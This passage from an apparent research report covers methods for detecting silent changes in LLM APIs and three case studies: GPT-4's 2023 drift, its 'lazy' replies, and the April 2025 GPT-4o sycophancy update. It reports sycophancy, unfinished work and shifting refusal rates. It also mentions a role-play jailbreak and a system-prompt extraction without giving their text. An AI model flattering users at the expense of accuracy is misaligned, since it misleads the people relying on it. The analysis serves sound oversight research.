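where a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the mean log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens seen in either. If three tokens had means of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.30 in one week and −0.62, −1.10 and −2.38 in the next, S would be (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.10. When a token drops off the list of most likely tokens in one response, the researchers give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then shows how often shuffled data would produce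 so large a distance.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some of them barely different from the originals. They scored each method by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model:

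| Method | Area under the curve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions clearly differ in cost, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary further training, though changes from a technique that alters the weights much less were hard to detect with any method.

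The team then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and recorded a change only when the distance between them was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them confirmed, on 29 endpoints from 7 providers. They wrote to several providers about the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

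Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which most of the monitored endpoints served. Even after accounting for how long the team tracked each endpoint, the providers serving open-weight models had roughly four times the rate of suspected changes. Those seven providers had 34 in about 32 endpoint-years, while OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 in about 11. Anyone can run a fixed copy of a model whose weights are published, but a hosting company can still change how it serves that model.

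The team found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This fits the company's promise not to change snapshots, although a threshold of 12 standard deviations would miss small changes.

Log-probability tracking works only where the API returns log probabilities. In one test of endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers, only 23% of those that responded returned them. OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, does not return them, so outsiders can't use this method on it.

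### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

The same group found a way to get much of this sensitivity from text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are tied, which they call border inputs. On most prompts, one token is clearly the most likely and remains so after a small change to the weights, so the reply looks the same. On a border input, a small change can break the tie and show up in the reply.

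Lowering the temperature magnifies the effect. A model gives each possible token a score, and if only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead over the second and T is the temperature. When d is zero, the model writes each token half the time at any temperature. Suppose retraining gives one token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a researcher would need an enormous number of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, and a handful of replies would be enough. But if the token had led by 2 to begin with, the model would have written it practically every time at that low temperature, both before and after the change.

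Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small changes to the weights. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test vanishes if a single token is most likely. If two or more tokens are tied for most likely, the signal grows without limit, except for rare weight changes that preserve the tie.

Exact ties are common enough to find, although they should be extremely rare because the scores could take any value. The researchers attribute this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to small fluctuations on busy servers. They send a large number of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They then sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks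 need only three replies per prompt.

When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so checking a single prompt once would produce many false alarms. The researchers therefore average over the prompts and, on live endpoints, count only shifts that last at least four days.

Checking an endpoint every hour would cost an average of $0.52 a year. Finding the prompts initially costs less than half a cent per endpoint. In tests on altered models, the method scored 0.9 on the same accuracy measure as above, at a cost of $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

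The team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. They could confirm one of them from Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that on January 29 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Developers who kept using the old name and didn't read the changelog may not have known. Two more of the changes, on DeepSeek endpoints at other companies, may have been similar redirections.

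The method requires control over the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow, and access to the first token the model writes. The researchers couldn't compare first tokens on two endpoints of Amazon's cloud service because those endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the answer.

### When honest providers differ

A developer who pays for access to an open-weight model can try to check that the provider is really running it by comparing the provider's replies with those of a local copy. But the replies can differ even if the provider is running the right model, because it may use a different default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalize repetition or add a system prompt.

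A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. The simplest null here is that the provider serves the model exactly as the developer does. A fairer null is composite, meaning that it includes many possibilities, in this case all the legitimate ways of serving the model. The developer should then raise an alarm only if the replies don't fit any of them. Gao and colleagues took a step towards this by accepting Meta's weights at either of two levels of precision. Widening the null protects honest providers but makes substitution harder to detect, because the threshold has to be high enough that even the most unusual honest configuration doesn't set off an alarm.

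*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for whether a provider is answering some requests with a cheaper model. The test assumes that changing a setting such as temperature shifts all the replies together, while substituting another model adds individual replies that look out of place. It needs only the text of the provider's replies and a local copy of the model the provider claims to use.

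The test first scores how surprising each reply is to the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 50% scores about 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores about 4.6. The score for a reply is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where s is the surprisal of each token, H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point and σ² is its variance. A reply that the claimed model might well have written has a z near zero. A reply with a z above 3 contains far more surprises than usual.

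Next, the researchers look for the single temperature at which the batch's scores add up to roughly zero. This absorbs much of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, they count the replies that still score above 3. To set a threshold for that count, they run the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they find the count that it exceeds in only 5% of simulated audits, and they use the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short replies from one model, they would flag a provider if more than 7 of 200 replies scored above 3.

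The team tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest and ordinary, serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To estimate the test's power, they mixed replies from cheaper models into replies from the claimed one. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. An audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges.

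The three weak results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the Qwen model under test. Detection rates were 33% and 42% on short replies and zero on longer replies from the developer's own platform. A provider that rolls back an update also replaces a model with its immediate predecessor, so API-TAIL may miss some of the changes that matter most for natural experiments.

Mei and colleagues also adapted two older tests to the composite null: model equality testing and a rank-based test. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based test as drawing one reply from the API and about 100 from a local copy, then checking whether the API's reply falls at a random place in the ranking. Neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison on short replies. Model equality testing had only two replies per prompt from each side in that comparison, far fewer than its designers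 used, but it also failed in a separate check with 10.

The false-alarm rate depends on which configurations the researchers include. When they left out repetition penalties and similar settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short replies. Including them lowered the rate to 3.5%. The researchers also set aside 10 endpoints with unusual settings. One openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. A developer who saw only the alarm could easily accuse that provider of substituting a model.

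### What a detected change leaves open

None of these tests identifies which part of the system changed. New weights, a rewritten system prompt and a faulty server could each produce the same test result. In the notation of the previous section, the researcher learns that Y is different but not whether m or s changed. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log-probability tracking can't distinguish a model update from a change in infrastructure. On one endpoint they monitored, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same. They think the provider probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between tokens and text.

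A date can still help narrow down the cause. Once researchers know when the outputs shifted, they can search the provider's changelog for that week, as the border-input team did with Together AI, or ask the provider. They can also use the date in an interrupted time series. But all of these studies tested APIs. If OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by editing its system prompt, an API test would not detect the change.

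A model's outputs can change a lot without the model becoming worse. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on a set of programming problems, and found that the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in score differences. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar scores, often because both endpoints did badly in different ways. For example, one endpoint wrote incorrect code where another version of the same model wrote gibberish.

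A researcher who wants to know whether a model has started flattering people more has to test for flattery specifically. The MMD can do this if the kernel compares only whether each reply flatters the user. For a single prompt, it then becomes the squared difference between the old and new rates of flattery, so a rise from 10% to 40% gives (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.09. But this version misses all other changes, and someone has to define flattery and judge every reply by that definition.

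## ChatGPT between March and June 2023: changed behavior or lost ability

By early summer 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. Some believed the company had degraded it to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws, though he objected to the lack of release notes.

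In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported measurements that seemed to prove the users right. Both models in the study are long obsolete, but it was the founding study of how deployed chat models change. The dispute over it was about whether a model that does worse on a test has lost an ability or only changed how it answers, a question that returns with every later update.

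### Two versions, one set of prompts

OpenAI's API offered snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, so the researchers could ask two versions of each model the same questions. They sent only a user message, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 so that replies would vary little.

The first version of the paper covered four tasks, and later versions covered eight. These are the final results for five of them:

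| Measure | Questions | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 1,000 | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Happy numbers, correct count | 500 | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 100 | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion questions answered | 1,506 | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Code accepted as written | 50 | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |

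A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Both models improved by about 2 points on 467 visual puzzles. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. GPT-4 improved most when it powered an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, rising from 1.2% to 37.8%. GPT-3.5 lost almost 9 points on the same task.

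The sensitive questions were requests a model is supposed to refuse, such as those for illegal ways to make money, and the researchers judged every reply by hand. GPT-4 refused more often in June and gave less explanation, so its average reply shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. It also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. With the jailbreak added, the March version answered 78% of the questions and the June version 31%, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both months.

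For one task, Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version of a model gave different answers when run twice. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the opinion questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats the two same-version figures as the closest published precedent for its own check on an unchanged model. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues' study and several later ones for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

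*ChatLog* (2023) shows how much harder the work is without snapshots. Its researchers tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and had to guess from jumps in the scores when OpenAI had updated the model. On a reading comprehension test, for example, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. On an emotion recognition test, it rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September.

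### Why a test with only primes can't measure ability

The prime-number test got the most attention. In the first version of the paper, the researchers gave the models 500 numbers and asked them to think step by step about whether each was prime, then answer yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. VentureBeat reported GPT-4's result as a drop of 95.2%.

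All 500 numbers were prime, so the test measured how often a model called primes prime, but not how often it wrongly called composite numbers prime. A model that can tell them apart calls most primes prime and few composites prime. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on this test, and one that calls every number composite scores 0%, though neither can distinguish primes from composites.

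On a test that is half primes and half composites,

accuracy = ½·a + ½·(1 − b) = ½ + ½·(a − b)

A model that always gives the same answer has a equal to b, so it scores 50% whichever answer it gives. A change in its default answer would not affect its score here, though it would move its score on the all-prime test from 100% to 0%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection within weeks, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called the numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and were guessing. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models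 Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor suggested that OpenAI might have changed GPT-4's usual guess by training it on more composite numbers after March.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper by August 1, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. They reported that GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set had fallen from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Their breakdown of the June answers implies that the model got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes (the 2.4% from the first version), a total of 511 out of 1,000. The June model was therefore giving the same answer to almost every question.

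The March score is harder to dismiss, because a model that always gives the same answer can't reach 84% on a test that is half primes and half composites. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognized about 70% of the composites, since (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor found that it recognized almost none of the composites they tested.

The choice of composites can explain the difference. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% overall. The match with GPT-4's score may be partly luck, but Chen and colleagues report that the March version correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such numbers to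 rule out shortcuts, and only about 5% of the composites in that range would have passed their filter. So the March version probably had some shallow skill at this task, and the June version didn't use it when asked the same way.

### Thinking step by step

The two teams also disagreed about whether the March version was reasoning. Asked whether 19,997 was prime, it listed every prime up to 139, stated that none of them divides the number and concluded that it was prime, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model was pretending to run the procedure. Chen and colleagues read its working for eight randomly chosen numbers and found that the logic was mostly sound and seven of the conclusions were correct. The eighth number may have been 4,323 or one like it. With 4,323, the model rightly tried dividing by 3 but reported a remainder, when the answer is exactly 1,441.

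There is better evidence in a comparison that got less attention. Chen and colleagues also asked the prime questions without the instruction to think step by step, which fills in all four combinations of model and setting:

| GPT-4 accuracy on primes and composites | Plain question | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June version | 51.0% | 51.1% |

Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's score fell by 32.9 points when the prompt included the step-by-step instruction but by only 8.6 points when it didn't. The instruction added 24.4 points in March and almost nothing in June. Reply lengths suggest the reason. With the instruction, replies averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, about the length of "[No]". The pattern is stronger for happy numbers, where GPT-4's score fell by 48.4 points with the instruction and rose from 27.0% to 32.0%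 without it, a gain small enough to be chance. Most of GPT-4's decline in mathematics therefore came from no longer writing out the steps.

In March, GPT-3.5 often wrote "No" before working through the steps, and sometimes then correctly concluded that the number was prime. The researchers scored the initial "No" as its answer. In June it wrote the steps first, so part of its improvement may come from this change in order rather than from better arithmetic.

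### Working code that failed the test

The code test used the 50 newest problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The researchers asked for code only and sent each reply, unedited, to LeetCode's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. VentureBeat misread these results as a decline in finding sums of integers, apparently because of a sample problem.

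By June, both models had begun putting three backticks before and after their code. Chat programs use these marks to display code in a neat box, but the judge tried to run them as part of the program and rejected the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study penalized the newer model for trying to be helpful and never evaluated whether its code was correct. A reader replied in the comments on AI as Normal Technology that the judge accepted only code that passed its tests, so the study did check correctness. The reader was right about what the judge accepted, but the score required both correct code and the right formatting, so it can't be used to tell which of them got worse.

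The revised paper separated them by removing the extra text and submitting the code again:

| Code accepted by the judge | As written | Extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 scored 42 points lower than the March version under one way of processing the replies and 18 points higher under the other. The improvement is less certain than the decline, because with 50 problems it means only nine more correct programs (35 instead of 26). But the result doesn't support the idea that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Chen and colleagues still considered the change a problem, because the prompt had asked for only the code and software that ran the replies automatically would have broken.

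### Ability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that a model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Models get most of their abilities from pre-training, the months of initial training on huge amounts of text, which is too expensive to repeat for each update. Companies then regularly adjust the model's behavior with fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training. We should therefore expect a model's behavior to vary a lot between updates while its abilities stay largely the same. In lecture slides that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had degraded, only that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit them.

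This reading is sound for the code results, where removing a few characters restored performance, but less secure for mathematics. Fine-tuning can damage abilities as well as hide them, and *ChatLog* suggests that an update made ChatGPT forget some of its abilities. To show that the June version could still do what the March version did, someone would have to find prompts that made it write out the steps and then measure its accuracy. A fair comparison would try many prompts on each version and compare the best results. A test with one prompt can show that performance fell with that prompt, but not whether the model lost the ability.

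Zaharia and Zou were more cautious than the headlines. Zaharia confirmed to the critics that the paper did not suggest OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 intentionally, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The revised paper proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and included direct tests of this. When asked to answer a question about each of 200 research abstracts with "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to the sensitive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It also became worse at following combined instructions. Its success rate at adding a comma to each word or at removing quotation marks changed by no more than 4 percentage points, but its success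 rate at doing both at once fell by 24 points.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The June version put its answers in brackets but capitalized the first letter, which the researchers counted as a failure. The test on 200 abstracts therefore mostly measured one small habit 200 times, much as the test on 500 primes had. On the Wikipedia agent task, by contrast, GPT-4 did much better in June. The agent's software could read only replies in a set format, and in one of the paper's examples, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the agent returned an error. GPT-3.5's instruction following didn't change consistently in either direction. It seems safer to conclude that GPT-4 changed which instructions it followed than that it got worse at following instructions overall.

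### What fixed prompts leave uncertain

Since both versions received the same questions and prompts, any difference beyond chance must come from what OpenAI served under the two names. The weights probably differed, but other parts of the service may have differed too. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June, but they could not tell whether the refusals came from further training or a separate filter.

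A fixed prompt gives the old version an advantage if developers tuned it to that version, and so does software tuned to read the old version's replies. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people have to write their prompts differently after a model changes. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have found the June version nearly useless, but one that started in June and wrote its software to ignore the backtick marks might have found that version better than the March one.

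Both companies would have been right about their own product, so the distinction between ability and behavior was little comfort to users. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this and criticized OpenAI for keeping snapshots available for only a few months. OpenAI conceded on July 20 that although most of its metrics had improved, performance might have worsened on some tasks.

The study can't show whether the complaints that made it famous were right. The researchers tested the API with short questions and a default system prompt, while most of the people complaining used ChatGPT, often in long conversations and with instructions they couldn't see.

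### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In a second wave of complaints that autumn, users reported that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving work unfinished, especially code. One user quoted by Digital Trends complained on November 28 that it had said a file was too long to convert and had written only the first three lines of a table. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the complaints had been building for months and continued after OpenAI introduced a new version, GPT-4 Turbo.

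On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness was not intentional and that model behavior can be unpredictable. Some users took this to mean that the model had changed by itself. In a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI clarified that it had not meant this. It explained that differences between versions can be subtle, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice if only some prompts give worse results.

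If OpenAI's account is accurate, no retraining after November 11 caused the laziness. But the November 11 update itself could have caused it, and users may have needed a few weeks to notice. OpenAI's statement covered only the model, so it doesn't rule out a change to ChatGPT's system prompt or other settings. Some of the increase in complaints may have come from people looking for laziness after others had reported it. Unlike the prime-number study, which compared two versions on a fixed set of prompts, the evidence here was mostly anecdotes, with no common set of tasks and few saved replies from before the change.

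One explanation that circulated was easy to test. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, and some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. If so, the model could become lazier as the date changed, without any change to its weights. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* claimed that many researchers considered this highly probable.

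The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date affects GPT-4 Turbo's replies by giving it the same programming task through the API with two system prompts, one with a date in May and the other with a date in December. The prime-number study compared different versions of the model, while Lynch kept the model the same and changed only the date. He reported that replies averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, from 477 replies each, and that the difference was statistically significant. The researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference.

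Even if Lynch's result were correct, December replies that were about 5% shorter would explain little of what users were complaining about, such as tables that stopped after three lines. Length is also a poor measure of laziness, because a shorter program may be just as complete. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). That suggests OpenAI had found something to fix, but Altman did not identify the cause in the announcement.

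## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025 and its rollback

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI published two explanations of the episode, giving far more detail than it had about the lazy GPT-4. Outsiders obtained the system prompts from before and after the first fix, and journalists later interviewed employees about the decision to launch. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often the withdrawn version flattered people.

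### Six days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In its second account of the episode, dated May 2, OpenAI said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Altman did, however, post on X that GPT-4o had improved in intelligence and personality. By Saturday he had conceded that it still "glazes too much" (praises excessively), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

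Users spent the weekend posting examples. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) highlighted a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick, which the model called genius. People shared such replies because they were extreme, so they show what the model could produce but not how often.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Altman reported on Tuesday that free users already had the old version and that paying users would get it later that day.

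ChatGPT therefore went through four states:

| Period | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | March version | Old wording |
| April 24 to late April 27 | April version | Old wording |
| Late April 27 to April 28 or 29 | April version | New wording |
| After the rollback | March version | New wording |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company also adjusted the prompt for the version that stayed in production. This change, shown in the last row, is easy to miss because "rollback" suggests a return to the earlier state. A user who got ChatGPT to print its instructions on May 6 received the new wording, which *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025) reproduces. The first row is less certain because it assumes GPT-4o's prompt did not change on the day of the update.

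If the table is right, OpenAI deployed all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts, which providers rarely do. Anyone who had sent the same few hundred questions to ChatGPT in each period could have estimated the separate effects of the weights and the prompt, and the interaction between them.

### The prompts before and after

OpenAI did not publish either prompt. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing them. CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), part of a collection of leaked prompts, contains a longer text of both.

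The old wording instructed GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", and to show genuine curiosity. The new wording instructed it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and maintain professionalism and honesty that represents OpenAI's values. Both versions allowed only one follow-up question at a time.

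The patch removed an instruction to imitate the user and added a ban on flattery, so even a precise measurement of its effect would not show which of these edits mattered.

Leaked prompts are not fully reliable, because a model may invent instructions when asked for them. The user who extracted the May 6 prompt first got a generic reply, then instructions the user labeled simulated. But the May 6 text opens with the same new wording as the text Pliny obtained a week earlier, and OpenAI has confirmed that it changed the prompt.

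OpenAI confirmed that the line in GPT-4o's old system prompt about matching the user's vibe did not cause the sycophancy, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, had earlier written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, initially took this to mean the line about the user's vibe, but later added a correction reporting OpenAI's confirmation.

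The line's history supports the correction. *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (2025) shows it in the prompt for two of OpenAI's reasoning models eight days before the GPT-4o update began. *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02* (SokolskyNikita, 2025) shows it still in the prompt for one of them, o3, on June 2. There was no comparable outcry about o3, so the line probably wasn't enough to cause extreme flattery on its own. It may still have contributed if the April version of GPT-4o acted on it more readily than other models did.

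### What each change could show

Replacing the March weights with the April weights allowed a before-and-after comparison. The jump in complaints was too large and quick to be easily explained by a gradual change in what people asked. Because OpenAI had changed several parts of training at once, as well as when the model saved memories, the comparison could show that the changes together increased flattery but not which of them was responsible.

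The prompt patch was a cleaner test, because the wording changed while the weights stayed the same for roughly a day. It could have shown how far a prompt can reduce flattery in a model that training has made sycophantic. OpenAI described the patch as a way to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but gave no figures. Even if the patch had worked perfectly, that would not have shown that the old prompt caused the sycophancy, because a new prompt can counteract behavior that comes from training.

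Comparing the restored version with the patched one could show the effect of the weights under the new prompt. OpenAI reported that the restored version gave more balanced responses. Most users, however, would have compared it with the replies they saw on Friday or Saturday, when the prompt was different too, so their comparison combines the effects of the prompt change and the rollback.

For a short period on April 29, free users had the old weights while at least some paying users still had the new ones. If both groups had the new prompt, a difference-in-differences comparison of the plans could isolate the effect of the weights. OpenAI may still have the logs to do this.

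Developers could also have tested the April version with prompts of their own choosing, through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, but only until the rollback.

The new weights are still the most likely main cause of the sycophancy. The vibe line was in the prompt before the trouble started, and OpenAI went ahead with the rollback after patching the prompt. OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-5 system card that prompts affect a model's outputs less than changes in post-training do. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that sycophancy learned in fine-tuning becomes embedded in the weights and is hard to remove by prompting. Both statements are expert judgments, and OpenAI could provide much better evidence by testing the old and new weights with each prompt and publishing the four sycophancy rates.

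### How a reward mixture can favor flattery

The first of OpenAI's two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison found this explanation relatively thin.

In its second account, OpenAI said the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

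Training makes replies with a higher total reward more likely. With several reward signals, the total can be a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that the company gives it. Adding a signal can change which reply wins even if the company leaves the primary signal alone.

In an invented example, a user presents a poor business plan and the model can give a frank or a flattering reply. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.30 higher than the flattering one. Adding user ratings shifts the scores toward the flattering reply by 0.12 after weighting, and two other changes to training each shift them by the equivalent of 0.10. If the company makes only one of these changes, the frank reply still leads by 0.18 or 0.20. If it makes all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.02.

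Small differences in reward can have large effects on behavior. One common method rewards good replies but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. If training runs to its optimum,

final odds of flattery = starting odds × e^(A/β)

where A is the flattering reply's advantage in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1. With only the primary signal, A is −0.30 and the trained model flatters the user about 5% of the time. Any one of the changes raises this to 12% or 14%, but all three together raise it to 55%. The separate increases add up to about 24 percentage points, while the combined increase is about 50. A company that tests each change separately could approve all of them and still get a sycophantic model.

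OpenAI has not shown that this explanation is correct. It called the explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes testing it by repeating the training with one change left out at a time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, describes a simpler cause. It reports that teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

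It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. But in its first account, OpenAI described such ratings as a normal part of how it trains models. The new element may have been the signal's form or weight.

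Memory further complicates the explanation because it was part of both the training changes and the deployment setting. OpenAI had seen cases where saved memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. If memory has this effect for some users, ChatGPT's responses to them will be more sycophantic even with the same weights and prompt. A researcher testing with a new account would then underestimate the sycophancy experienced by someone with a year of saved chats.

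### The decision to launch

Most of OpenAI's tests favored the update. Offline evaluations, in which the model responds to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users in A/B tests against the existing one, and these users seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment evaluation for it. OpenAI was studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later admitted that this was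 a mistake.

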